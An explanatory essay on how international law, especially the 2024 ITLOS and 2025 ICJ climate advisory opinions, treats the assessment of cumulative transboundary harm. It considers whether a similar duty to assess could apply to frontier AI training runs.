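# Cumulative impact assessment in the ITLOS and ICJ climate opinions as a model for AI training runs

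## What is impact assessment in international law, and why is cumulative harm hard for it?

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of the likely effects of a planned activity, which a government obtains before it authorises the activity. Most people know it as a domestic procedure for projects such as motorways and power stations, but international law also requires a state to study the damage first if it plans something likely to do serious damage in another country. This rule developed around harms with one source and one victim, whereas cumulative harm comes from many activities together, each of which may be insignificant alone. Climate change is the standard example. In 2024 and 2025, two international courts nonetheless concluded that states should assess activities that contribute to harm of this kind. Some risks of advanced artificial intelligence may also be cumulative.

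### From Trail Smelter to Pulp Mills

The requirement to assess comes from an older, broader duty. Under customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them as law, a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from doing significant harm beyond it. This duty, also called the no-harm rule, goes back to a 1941 arbitration over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged land in the United States. The arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, provided that the case is of "serious consequence" and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) traced the duty to this award in its climate opinion, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). It also cited its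 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, on a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states, and its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which extended the duty to areas that no state controls.

No state can guarantee that nothing harmful will cross its border, so courts apply a standard of due diligence, under which a state meets its duty if it did what it reasonably could to prevent the harm, even if the harm still occurred. The required effort depends on the state's means and increases with the likelihood and severity of the harm. The state must enforce its laws with some vigilance as well as pass good ones.

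Impact assessment entered general international law through a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes how Uruguay, over Argentina's strenuous objections, authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the bank of the river that divides the two countries. In its April 2010 judgment, the ICJ observed that so many states had adopted impact assessment that it "may now be considered a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. The wording is cautious, but the ICJ has since treated the point as settled. It also tied impact assessment to due diligence, so a state that skips the assessment has not exercised the care required of it.

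The study must come before the project, according to the summary of the case in the Climate Litigation Database, a public collection of court decisions. The ICJ left each state to decide, in its own legislation or in the permit procedure, what the study must cover. In 2010, therefore, the state doing the assessment could largely decide whether to count discharges from other operators' mills.

### One source on one river

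The classic trigger for an impact assessment is a planned activity that may cause significant harm across a border. For example, a company wants to build a factory on a river, a few kilometres upstream of a border. The assessor samples the water before construction, works out from the design what the factory will discharge, and predicts how the water at the border will change. The water's condition before construction is the baseline against which the assessor measures the factory's contribution. The difference between the baseline and the prediction comes from the factory, because nothing else has changed. If the difference looks significant, the state knows to consult its downstream neighbour, and it can require a filter, move the site, or prevent the harm by refusing the permit.

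All of this works because there is only one pipe. The total harm to the river equals the factory's contribution to it, so the assessor can test either for significance. Whether the permit is granted also determines whether the harm occurs at all.

The International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015) decided two joined cases about the San Juan River, on the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It held that the principle behind *Pulp Mills* covers any proposed activity, industrial or not, that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. Under the judgment, a state must first ascertain whether there is a risk of significant transboundary harm, which practitioners call screening. If there is, the state must carry out the full assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour in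 good faith where this is needed to settle on preventive measures.

The two cases came out differently at the screening stage. Nicaragua planned to dredge the lower San Juan, and a 2006 study indicated that this would not significantly affect the flow of the neighbouring Colorado River, which experts for both countries later confirmed. Because there was no risk of significant harm, Nicaragua did not owe a transboundary assessment. Costa Rica's road did carry such a risk, since it was nearly 160 km long and followed the river for 108 km, in places within five metres of the bank, often on slopes and close to protected wetlands. Costa Rica claimed to have made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one, and its later studies came too late because the risk must be evaluated beforehand. It had therefore breached the duty to assess, even though the ICJ went on to find that the road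 had caused Nicaragua no significant harm.

The reasoning behind that last finding shows how the ICJ treated a small contribution to an existing load. Nicaragua estimated that 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes of sediment washed off the road each year. Costa Rica estimated about 75,000 tonnes and thought even this too high. The experts estimated that the river already carried around 13 million tonnes a year, so the road supplied at most 2 per cent of the load. The ICJ would not infer significant harm from such a share, particularly as the load varies so much naturally. Nicaragua also argued that the harm was cumulative, because deforestation and poor land use in Costa Rica had already overloaded the river and any further sediment was bound to do damage. The ICJ rejected this argument because Nicaragua had not shown that the extra sediment pushed the river past a critical level, and nobody had determined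 a maximum allowable load.

So the judgment does not establish that 2 per cent can never matter, and the result might have been different for a river with less natural sediment. On Nicaragua's upper estimate, fifty roads like this one would deliver about 12.5 million tonnes a year, roughly as much as the whole river carried, yet the lawyers for each road could truthfully say it added 2 per cent or less.

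### Ten thousand small sources

Suppose two countries share a lake whose fish begin to die once 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant enter it in a year. Screening would trigger a full assessment for a single factory that plans to discharge 5,000 tonnes a year. If 10,000 workshops instead apply for permits one after another, each to discharge half a tonne a year, the total is the same.

The official who screens the first workshop compares its half a tonne with the lake's capacity of 1,000 tonnes, finds that it is 0.05 per cent, and rightly concludes that the workshop poses no risk of significant harm. The second application looks the same, and so does the two-thousandth, which brings the lake to its limit. Later workshops look even less harmful, because the official measures each one against the growing total of pollution in the lake. The two-thousandth accounts for 0.05 per cent of that total when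 it opens, and the ten-thousandth for only 0.01 per cent. Case-by-case screening clears all 10,000, and the lake ends up in the same condition as it would have with the factory.

Lowering the screening threshold until it catches a half-tonne discharge would not help much. The authorities would have to commission 10,000 full assessments, and an honest assessor would write in each that the lake will be in practically the same state whether or not that workshop opens. If all the others are running, refusing one permit lowers the load from 5,000 tonnes to 4,999.5, and the fish still die. A test based on a critical level, like the one Nicaragua relied on, does no better, because it would single out whichever workshop applied when the load was close to that level, even though that workshop discharges the same amount as the others.

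Each official has judged the file in front of them correctly. The classic trigger for an assessment was built on cases where a significant harm comes from a significant contribution, but here the harm is significant and no single workshop's contribution is. Every workshop should face an assessment if the assessor asks whether the lake is in danger, but none should if the assessor asks whether that particular workshop endangers it.

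Greenhouse gases make cumulative harm even harder to assess. Every country emits them, so no single permit authority sees more than a fraction of the applications. They mix in the atmosphere, so there is no downstream neighbour to consult, and the harm comes from emissions accumulated over generations as well as from this year's. In the ICJ climate proceedings, some participants argued that the duty to prevent harm covers only direct harm across a border, as in the earlier cases, and so does not apply to climate change, which is cumulative and global. Most participants and the ICJ disagreed.

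### The two courts and who asked them

An advisory opinion is a court's statement of the law, given on request. Unlike a judgment, it is not binding. But the duties it describes may well already bind states through treaties or customary law, so a state that disregards the opinion risks breaching those duties if the court has described them correctly.

The ICJ, in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Its 15 judges settle disputes between states and answer legal questions from United Nations organs and specialised agencies. *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), by the research institute IISD, traces the climate request to a campaign started by young people in the Pacific. The island state of Vanuatu took up the campaign, and in 2023 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the request without opposition. It asked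 what international law as a whole obliges states to do to protect the climate system, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused significant harm to it. In December 2024, 96 states and 11 international organisations addressed the judges, and on 23 July 2025 the ICJ answered unanimously.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, is a specialist court for the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty with 169 parties according to the law and policy journal Just Security. The Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, which Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda founded in 2021, requested the tribunal's opinion in December 2022. The Commission then had six member states from the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to BIICL's *A Commentary on ITLOS' Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*. Its question was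 narrower than the General Assembly's. It asked what specific obligations the treaty's parties have, including those to prevent, reduce and control pollution of the sea in relation to the effects of climate change, according to IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change*. ITLOS announced its opinion, which was also unanimous, in a press release of 21 May 2024, *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*.

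### Training runs

The activity to compare with an emitting project is the training run, the computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. The model behind a chatbot is essentially a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. Computers set these numbers during training. They show the model an enormous quantity of text and other data, measure how far its predictions fall from the correct continuation, and shift each number slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, they repeat this process for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Further runs may then improve the model on particular kinds of task, such as writing software, by reinforcing the attempts that succeed. The result is a file that its owner can run on many machines at once, and that anyone who obtains a copy can also run.

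Seen as a project, a training run at the frontier, the highest general capability of its time, is not unlike the factory on the river. It has an operator, a budget and a starting date, and somebody has to decide to go ahead. The harms that worry people are less tidy, since they may depend on many runs by many developers. A single run might add to a shared risk in three ways:

- **Aggregate risk:** it may add to the total risk from all frontier AI development taken together, even if the model that it produces would be tolerable as the only one in the world.
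- **Capability diffusion:** it may create a capability that later spreads from its first developer to others, including users without safeguards.
- **Racing:** it may lead rival developers or states to speed up or to shorten their own safety work.

An official who screened training runs one at a time might clear all of them, as with the workshops on the lake. The two courts have said that this is not good enough for greenhouse gases. Could a state assess a single training run, before it starts, for its contribution to risks that no run creates alone?

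## What did the two climate opinions say about assessing cumulative harm?

Both courts said that a state may miss a serious harm if it looks at each emitting project in isolation, but they differed in how firmly they said this and in what they expected states to do about it. Neither said that every project that emits greenhouse gases now needs its own impact assessment, although people often summarise the opinions that way.

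A state has to screen planned activities to decide which ones to study, and then decide what each study will cover. It could consider cumulative effects at either stage. If officials consider the combined discharge of the 10,000 workshops on the lake only when they write a study, the screening will exempt every workshop and no study will be written.

### Article 206 of the law of the sea convention

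ITLOS (2024) relied on article 206 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It requires a state to assess the potential effects of a planned activity within its jurisdiction or control, "as far as practicable", when the state has "reasonable grounds for believing" that the activity could substantially pollute the sea or cause significant and harmful changes to it. The state must also report the results. ITLOS treated greenhouse gas emissions as a form of marine pollution because they warm the oceans and make them more acidic.

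ITLOS read "planned" to mean that the study comes before the project. The clause covers private and public projects, on land and at sea, so it applies to an inland coal-fired power station. The words "reasonable" and "as far as practicable" give each state some discretion, as arbitrators had found in 2016 in a dispute between the Philippines and China over the South China Sea. In paragraph 361, however, ITLOS limited that discretion. Whether an activity may cause such harm is "a matter of objective determination based on facts and scientific knowledge", and potential harm is enough, so a government cannot avoid a study just by announcing that it sees no cause for concern. The precautionary approach, under which states should not put off preventive measures merely because the science is uncertain, may narrow the discretion further.

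ITLOS dealt only briefly with the threshold in article 206. The article appears to contain two alternative thresholds, because it refers to substantial pollution "or" significant and harmful changes. In paragraph 362 the judges remarked that this distinction has little relevance for greenhouse gases, given their impact on the sea. But that impact comes from all emissions together, not from any single power station. The judges did not say in that paragraph whether an official should compare one plant's emissions or the world's with the threshold.

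In paragraph 365, ITLOS held in cautious terms that article 206 "does not preclude" an assessment from covering the cumulative impacts of the planned activity and others, as well as the activity's own effects. It observed that activities which are insignificant in isolation may have significant effects when they interact with others. Article 206 therefore permits a state to study cumulative effects, but ITLOS had just confirmed in paragraph 363 that each state determines the content of its assessments in its own legislation. On these paragraphs alone, it is hard to say that a state which leaves out cumulative effects has broken the treaty.

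ITLOS was firmer in paragraph 367, where it concluded that any planned activity that may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes through greenhouse gas emissions, "including cumulative effects, shall be subjected to an environmental impact assessment". The words "including cumulative effects" have two possible readings. On the narrow reading, the activity must still be one that may cause significant harm, though some of that harm may arise in combination with other sources. On the wide reading, any activity that adds to a significant total needs an assessment, which would include every new source of carbon dioxide, however small. The narrow reading fits better with ITLOS's caution in paragraph 365 and with the phrase "as far as practicable", which ITLOS linked to the differing capabilities of states, but the judges did not choose between the two.

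The combined effects of activities can become dangerous after states have permitted them, so articles 204 and 205 matter for cumulative harm. Article 204 requires states to monitor the effects of activities they have permitted, and article 205 requires them to publish what they find or pass it to an international organisation that will. ITLOS described the duty to monitor permitted activities as continuing, and as stricter than the general duty to monitor the state of the sea. A permit authority that took this duty seriously would review its earlier permits as the combined effects grew.

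ITLOS was interpreting UNCLOS, which some states, including the United States, have not joined. But the tribunal noted that the obligation to conduct impact assessments is also part of customary law. Tanaka's *Resilience of UNCLOS in the Context of the Ocean-Climate Nexus* presents the opinion as an example of how due diligence works within an older treaty, since the opinion extends impact assessment to a new source of marine pollution without changing the treaty's text.

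### A risk that comes from the sum of activities

The General Assembly had asked about international law as a whole, so the ICJ also had to say what customary law requires. Mayer points out in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* that the court's conclusions on customary law apply to every state, including those outside the climate treaties. The reasoning on cumulative harm is in paragraphs 274 to 279 of the text that the United Nations circulated in August 2025.

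The ICJ starts from the duty to prevent significant harm, which arises as soon as there is a risk of such harm. The size of the risk depends on the probability and severity of the harm taken together, and the long-term risks of present activities count as well. Paragraph 276 covers harm that could go undetected if activities were screened one by one. The ICJ held that there may be a risk of significant harm where the harm comes from the combined effect of acts by various states and private actors, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share. It said that "States must assess the possible cumulative effects" of their own acts and of the planned activities under their jurisdiction or control.

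The ICJ supported this by quoting ITLOS's observation about activities that are insignificant in isolation. ITLOS had made the observation to explain why article 206 leaves room for a cumulative study, but the ICJ used it to support a requirement, worded as "must". The ICJ opinion is therefore stronger on this point, though its sentence does not require states to carry out the cumulative assessment project by project.

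In paragraph 277, the ICJ found that the sum of all emitting activities over time produces the risk to the climate, not any specific activity. It added that individual conduct can still give rise to the duty of prevention, even if it is "environmentally insignificant in isolation". Paragraph 279 helps to reconcile these two statements. The duty arises from "the general risk of significant harm to which States contribute" through activities within their jurisdiction or control, so a state owes it because of total emissions. An official applying this reasoning to the lake would ask whether the lake is in danger and whether the workshop discharges into it. She would not need to show that the workshop's half a tonne makes the difference.

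That corrects the screening question, but the answer is now the same for all 10,000 workshops, and nobody can write that many useful studies.

### Two levels of assessment

The ICJ addressed the assessment of cumulative harm in paragraphs 297 and 298. It described the assessment of individual projects as one expression of "a more general rule requiring the assessment of risks to the environment". If the duty is to assess risk, a state can fulfil it in more than one form, and the form should suit the risk. For greenhouse gases, the ICJ thought it may be reasonable for states to use "general procedures covering different forms of activities". Planners call this a programme-level or strategic assessment, because it covers a whole class of activities, a plan or a policy at once.

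Suppose a country has decided to emit no more than 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and its energy ministry expects applications for 40 gas-fired power stations that would each emit 3 million tonnes a year. An official assessing one application finds that the station would use 1 per cent of the limit. A general study of all 40 finds that together they would use 40 per cent. The ministry learns this before it grants any permits, when it can still choose to approve fewer stations.

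Even where there is a general study, the ICJ said that states may still have to assess the specific climate effects of a proposed activity, such as its downstream effects. For example, most of an oil field's emissions come from customers who burn the oil, often in another country. The ICJ also considered it "important that all States provide for and conduct EIAs" for "particularly significant" individual activities that contribute to emissions, based on the best available science.

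It wanted these individual studies because they could reveal previously unknown ways of reducing a project's emissions. For example, a study of a power station might show that installing a different turbine or selling the waste heat to a nearby customer would cut the station's emissions by a tenth. Such a study is useful even if the station makes no measurable difference to global temperature.

The ICJ did not explain what makes an activity "particularly significant". It gave no tonnage or percentage and did not say whether to count emissions in one year or over the life of the project. It again left the content of an assessment to each state. Two states could therefore set cut-offs a hundredfold apart and both claim to follow paragraph 298. Their freedom would still have limits, because the ICJ also held in paragraph 300 that whether an element of due diligence applies in a given situation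 must be determined objectively.

The duty to notify also had to be adapted, because a state approving a coal mine has no particular neighbour to notify about its emissions. In paragraph 299 the ICJ found notification and consultation "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to address harm to the climate. Its example was a change of policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. It also mentioned information that states need to co-operate meaningfully. The test is the effect on a common effort, not on a particular neighbour as in the river cases.

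One state cannot settle alone the total against which a project is compared. Under paragraph 305, states must co-operate to achieve concrete emission reduction targets, or a methodology for determining what each state should contribute. They do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms of collective action. They keep some discretion over how to regulate their emissions, but they may not present their efforts as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny.

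### What states must do, and what they may do

The verbs in the two opinions vary considerably in strength, and much of the confusion about the opinions comes from reading every verb as "must".

| Strength of the wording | ITLOS | ICJ |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Assess planned activities that may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea through emissions, "including cumulative effects"; monitor permitted activities; publish the results | Assess the possible cumulative effects of state acts and planned activities; co-operate on targets or on a method for determining contributions |
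| Permitted | Cover cumulative and socio-economic impacts in a study | Assess the risk from emissions through general procedures that cover many activities |
| Called important or "warranted" | | Conduct individual assessments of particularly significant projects; notify and consult when an activity significantly affects collective efforts |

Under the ICJ opinion, a state could assess village bakeries through a general procedure, perhaps a single study of emissions from small businesses. ITLOS requires a study only for activities that reach the threshold in article 206, which a bakery does not reach on the narrow reading. A state that approved a large new coal mine with no climate assessment at all would have ignored paragraph 276 of the ICJ opinion. If it had only a general study of its mining sector, its position would be easier to defend, because the ICJ wrote "important" rather than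 "must" about particularly significant projects.

The softer wording still has some legal weight. Both courts judge states by due diligence, and a judge in a later case could well decide that due diligence includes something the ICJ called important, at least for a state with the money and expertise to do it. The ICJ held that due diligence also requires states to seek the scientific information they need to assess the probability and seriousness of harm, so a rich state could not easily plead ignorance.

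### The drop in the ocean

One objection is that a single project, or even a single country, produces such a small share of the world's emissions that the climate will be practically the same with or without them. The objector concludes that these emissions cause no significant harm that anyone could have a duty to prevent. Nearly every emitter can truthfully say that its own emissions make this little difference.

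In their written statements of March 2024, the United States (2024) and New Zealand (2024), which resisted a broad duty, accepted that human emissions are warming the planet and that the response has to be collective. But they argued that the customary duty to prevent harm across borders had developed in response to a different sort of problem, and that states had already agreed in the climate treaties, above all the Paris Agreement of 2015, on how to tackle climate change.

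The United States pointed out that the earlier cases all concerned harm traceable to an identifiable "point" source. It listed a smelter, a nuclear detonation, a dam, a railway, two pulp mills, a hydroelectric plant, the dredging of a river and a road. Greenhouse gases have no single source, and their harm is global, whereas the earlier harms mostly affected neighbouring or nearby states. The link between source and damage is also far longer. On this view, the damage from a particular drought or hurricane is "extremely difficult—if not impossible—to attribute to any specific quantum" of emissions, let alone to one source.

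New Zealand's point about control is harder to answer. In the earlier cases, the polluting state knew of the risk and could stop it. No single state can stop climate change, because it cannot undo past emissions, some of which date from before anyone knew they were harmful, or control what other states emit now or later. If due diligence is a duty to use all the means at a state's disposal, and none of them will prevent the harm, it is fair to ask what the duty requires.

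Both governments also argued that even if the customary duty applied, a state would meet it by carrying out its obligations under the climate treaties. Under the Paris Agreement, each party sets its own target, known as a nationally determined contribution, and is expected to make each new target more ambitious than the last. The United States argued that any duty to assess impacts was likewise fulfilled, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, had already completed six major assessments of the risks from emissions. It said states fulfilled any duty to notify by filing reports and attending the annual climate conferences. In a further submission of December 2024, the United States (2024) added that due diligence gives states wide discretion in choosing their measures, and that what it requires cannot be specified in advance,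 including for fossil fuel production.

They had some support from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. When it published draft guidelines on the protection of the atmosphere in 2021, the Commission regarded the duty to prevent significant harm as firmly established for air pollution that crosses a border but, as the United States noted, "still somewhat unsettled" for global problems such as climate change. So in 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that customary law extended this duty to climate change.

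### The answer

The ICJ accepted most of these facts. It agreed that climate change differs from earlier cases, that the risk comes from the sum of activities, and that states can avert it only through a co-ordinated response. But it held in paragraph 279 that the "diffuse and multifaceted nature" of the conduct does not prevent the duty from applying. The court's formal answer to the General Assembly, as Verfassungsblog quotes it, includes the duty among the obligations that customary law imposes on states regarding greenhouse gases.

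An emitter who says "my share is too small to matter" assumes that a duty exists only where one actor's share is enough to cause significant harm. The ICJ declined to assume that, which defeats the simplest version of the argument. The judges found that the total is dangerous and that every state adds to it, and they placed the duty on every state on that basis. They did not offer a theory of why a tiny contribution counts, or name a size below which a project no longer matters.

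The ICJ and ITLOS answer New Zealand's point about control by combining two duties. The duty to prevent harm covers activities within a state's jurisdiction, and the duty to co-operate covers the rest. A state cannot switch off another country's power stations, but it can regulate its own and negotiate in good faith about the others. Under paragraph 304 of the ICJ opinion, states should as far as possible co-operate with one another when taking individual measures. ITLOS likewise held that the duty to co-operate continues after states adopt a treaty such as the Paris Agreement.

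The fallback position did better. The ICJ refused to treat the climate treaties as *lex specialis*, a special set of rules that displaces the general ones. According to Jahn, Vinken and El Mahmoud (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, this refusal allowed the judges to derive obligations from sources beyond the Paris Agreement. But the ICJ said that a state's compliance with the climate treaties suggests that it substantially complies with its customary duties to prevent harm and to co-operate. A state outside the treaties may also fulfil those duties if it co-operates in an equivalent way, but it must show that its policies conform. The practical difference between the ICJ's position and New Zealand's may therefore be modest for most governments most of the time.

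The ICJ relied heavily on the IPCC and called its reports the best available science, so governments don't have to prove again that emissions are warming the planet. But IPCC reports don't show how much a proposed gas field will emit, or whether a different design would emit less. In paragraph 298, the court calls for individual impact assessments where that kind of information matters most.

One objection from the United States went largely unanswered. It argued in a footnote that customary law contains no general duty to carry out an impact assessment wherever there is a risk of significant harm across a border. It said the ICJ had announced such a duty in *Pulp Mills* after little examination of state practice and none of *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law obliges them to act as they do. Many states carry out these assessments because a treaty requires them to, which is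 weak evidence of a separate custom. The United States also quoted Judge Donoghue's separate opinion in the San Juan River case, which criticized the ICJ for giving no reasons for how it formulated the duties to notify and consult. In its 2025 paragraphs on assessment, the ICJ cited its own earlier judgments and offered no new survey of practice. Few states are now likely to contest the basic duty, but the new and more detailed parts of paragraphs 298 and 299 rest mainly on the judges' own authority.

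In those paragraphs, the ICJ also did not discuss the claim that stopping one project changes little because another will take its place. National courts have had to address that claim.

### Shared responsibility and causation

The United States had doubted that anyone could attribute climate damage to a particular source. The ICJ addressed this problem in answering the General Assembly's other question, on the consequences for states that break their obligations. Some participants had argued that the law of state responsibility, the general rules on what follows from a breach, could not deal with harm that so many states cause over so long a time.

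The ICJ first identified the wrongful act as a state's breach of its obligations to protect the climate, rather than the emission of greenhouse gases as such. A state could commit such a breach by, for instance, failing to take appropriate action over fossil fuel production, exploration licences or subsidies. This also covers emissions by private companies, because a state is responsible for failing to regulate a company with due diligence, even if the company's conduct is not treated as the state's own.

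The ICJ found that the rules still apply when many states are involved. It said in paragraph 429 that it is scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. It also recalled its 2022 judgment in the case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, where it had said that responsibility for an injury with several causes may have to be divided among the actors. An injured state may bring a separate claim against any state whose wrongful act damaged the climate system.

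Under paragraph 433 of the ICJ opinion, a state can be responsible for a breach whether or not the breach caused any damage. Causation matters when an injured state claims reparation for the damage. Some participants argued that causation is impossible to establish for climate change, and others that judges should presume it. The ICJ found neither argument convincing. It kept its usual standard, "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and considered it flexible enough for climate cases.

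A claimant would have to prove two links. The first is that a given event or trend, such as an increase in heatwaves, is attributable to human-made climate change, which science can establish in many cases. The second is the extent to which the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states, which judges would have to examine case by case. The ICJ conceded that the causal link is "more tenuous than in the case of local sources of pollution", but held that this does not make it impossible to identify.

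Foster (2025) writes that the ICJ "sketches a pathway" for establishing causation. "Sketches" is fair, because the ICJ did not work out any state's share of any damage. It was confident that contributions can be measured, but it had in mind national totals for states, which report their emissions under the climate treaties. A claimant trying to tie a particular flood to a particular power station would get little help from these paragraphs.

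A government that fails to carry out a required impact assessment breaches its duty even if nobody can show that the project did any damage, as Costa Rica did with its road. Assessing a project's contribution before it goes ahead is also easier than claiming compensation afterwards, because the assessor needs a good estimate of what the project will add to the total but does not have to trace it through to a particular flood.

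### How lawyers and governments received the opinions

Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, counted the application of customary law to greenhouse gas emissions among the opinion's "spectacular rulings". In May 2026 New Zealand joined 141 countries in supporting a United Nations resolution that backed the opinion (Te Ao Māori News, *UN backs landmark ICJ climate ruling with New Zealand in support*, 2026). Its vote makes it harder to maintain that the duty does not apply to climate change, though it does not mean that New Zealand now agrees with every paragraph. By August 2026 Papadaki (2026) had described the practice relevant to the opinion as significant.

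Lawyers disagree more about the value of duties that are mainly procedural. Critics have long complained that international environmental law substitutes procedure for agreement on substance, so that states study, notify and consult while the harm continues. Jahn and colleagues present the opposing view that procedures can redress imbalances of power, make governments more accountable and leave room for substantive rules to develop gradually. They think the opinion's reliance on due diligence strengthens the substantive obligations. That seems right for a state that does its studies honestly and has a target to measure them against, but a state without a target could assess every project and still approve them all.

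Mayer is more reserved. He finds it clear that the customary rules apply to every state, but much less clear what the duty of prevention requires. A government could review its energy plans once every five years and individually assess only projects that emit more than a million tonnes a year. It would then have a general procedure and a rule for large projects, but neither opinion gives a judge a way to decide whether a million tonnes is the right threshold or whether five years is too long to wait.

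## Do the climate opinions apply to AI development?

The claim that the climate opinions apply to AI can mean three things. The first is that the opinions cover the greenhouse gases a training run causes, which is true but leaves out the dangers of the model itself. The second is that the customary duty behind the opinions already obliges states to assess those dangers. This would matter most if true, but it is the hardest to defend. The third and most modest is that governments could copy the courts' approach in a treaty or national law, whatever customary law requires. For the dangers of the model itself, this claim is the strongest because it does not depend on any disputed point of international law.

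### A training run's own emissions

The opinions exempt no industry. The ICJ read the General Assembly's question as covering the full range of human activities that contribute to climate change by emitting greenhouse gases. The computers in a data centre emit no greenhouse gases, but the power stations that supply them often do, as do those that supply aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity.

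To estimate a run's emissions, an official needs to know how much power the site draws, how long the run lasts and how much carbon dioxide the electricity supply emits per kilowatt-hour. For example, a run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 million kilowatt-hours. On a grid that burns a good deal of gas and coal and emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the run causes 96,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. On a mostly hydroelectric or nuclear grid that emits 40 grams, it causes 9,600 tonnes.

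Neither figure obviously makes the run "particularly significant", the ICJ's phrase for activities that states should assess individually. A gas-fired power station that emits 3 million tonnes a year produces about thirty times the run's emissions on the dirtier grid. But the ICJ set no cut-off, so a state that chose 50,000 tonnes would have to assess the run on the dirtier grid but not on the cleaner one.

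The run is also an awkward unit to assess, because the company then uses the same chips to train the next model or serve customers. If the site drew 100 megawatts all year on the dirtier grid, it would account for about 350,000 tonnes, and a site ten times as large would account for about 3.5 million, more than the power station. Assessing the data centre could do more good than assessing the run, because the company can still change the location and power supply before it builds. A preprint, *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers*, takes this approach with 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It examines how carbon intensity and water stress affect where companies build, and estimates the environmental costs that cross borders.

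The legal position on emissions is therefore fairly secure, but officials could not learn from an emissions study whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's computers. A training run on hydroelectric power would pass easily, however dangerous the resulting model was.

### The argument from custom

To reach those other dangers, a lawyer has to argue that the customary duty was never only about the environment. The argument has four premises:

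1. A state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states, whatever the kind of harm.
2. This general rule includes a duty to assess risky activities in advance.
3. Some training runs contribute to a risk of serious harm in other countries.
4. Where many activities create a risk together, the state must assess their cumulative effects, as the ICJ held for emissions.

If all four are true, a state must assess the training runs on its territory, including what they add to risks that no run creates alone.

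The general rule has good support in ICJ case law. In *Corfu Channel*, the court held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) draws two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real possibility of preventing or reducing it. The ICJ later applied similar reasoning to Iran's failure to protect the United States embassy in Tehran.

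The history of due diligence supports the same conclusion. Ridings (2024), in *La diligence due en droit international*, traces it to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners and their property, before it was applied to pollution. In the climate proceedings, most participants argued from the "general nature" of the no-harm principle that the duty covers the climate, and the ICJ accepted that it had derived the environmental duty from that principle.

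The duty to assess is harder to detach from environmental law. Lawyers often treat the no-harm rule and the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as the same thing, but Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, suggests separating them in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*. He would treat the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the duty of prevention as its more specific environmental version, which includes the requirement of impact assessment. If he is right, a state that knowingly tolerates a dangerous AI project might break the no-harm rule, but it would not follow that the state must commission an impact assessment before every large training run.

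The International Law Commission has not settled the question. It took up due diligence as a topic in 2025, with Ridings as special rapporteur, and its *Due diligence in international law* page still listed the outcome as work in progress in May 2026. Oyarzábal notes that the International Law Association, a non-governmental body of lawyers, abandoned a similar study because it lacked a workable method. He also warns against treating environmental practice as a template for other fields, since some of its elements may be too closely tied to environmental law.

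The Commission could still endorse a wider duty. According to Oyarzábal, several states argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm and has no minimum threshold of significance. He also asks the Commission to examine what a state ought to have known, and notes that greater technological capability raises that standard. A government that tests AI models itself would then struggle to claim it did not know what they can do.

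### Physical consequences

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm are the closest thing to a general code on hazardous activities. According to a United Nations note on their history, the Commission began work in 1978 on the harmful consequences of acts that international law does not prohibit. The law of state responsibility deals with wrongful acts and had left out lawful activities that cause harm despite due care. Training runs are activities of this kind, since no general rule of international law prohibits them.

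Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles protect people and property as well as the environment. But they apply only to activities that may cause harm through their physical consequences, so they exclude, for example, the damage one country's interest rates do to another country's economy.

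The immediate physical consequences of a training run are heat, emissions and a stored model file. If a model trained in one country later helps a criminal in another make a pathogen, the deaths are physical, but they occur only after the company releases the model or loses control of it and the criminal does the laboratory work. Effluent from a factory, by contrast, reaches the neighbour's water without any further decision by anyone.

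A lawyer who favours the wider duty can reply that the deaths were foreseeable, and that a state should not escape its duty merely because the danger crossed the border as information. This reply is more persuasive if an AI system itself shuts down a neighbouring state's power grid, because the harm then does not depend on a criminal's separate decision. It fails for harm with no physical effects, such as a manipulated election. The question cannot be settled from the articles, since the Commission may have left out harms that custom covers.

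The low probability of an AI disaster is less of an obstacle. Institut de Droit International (2025), a resolution by a learned society of international lawyers, defines the risk of harm to include "a low probability of disastrous impacts". This definition would fit many fears about AI, but the resolution concerns only the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas.

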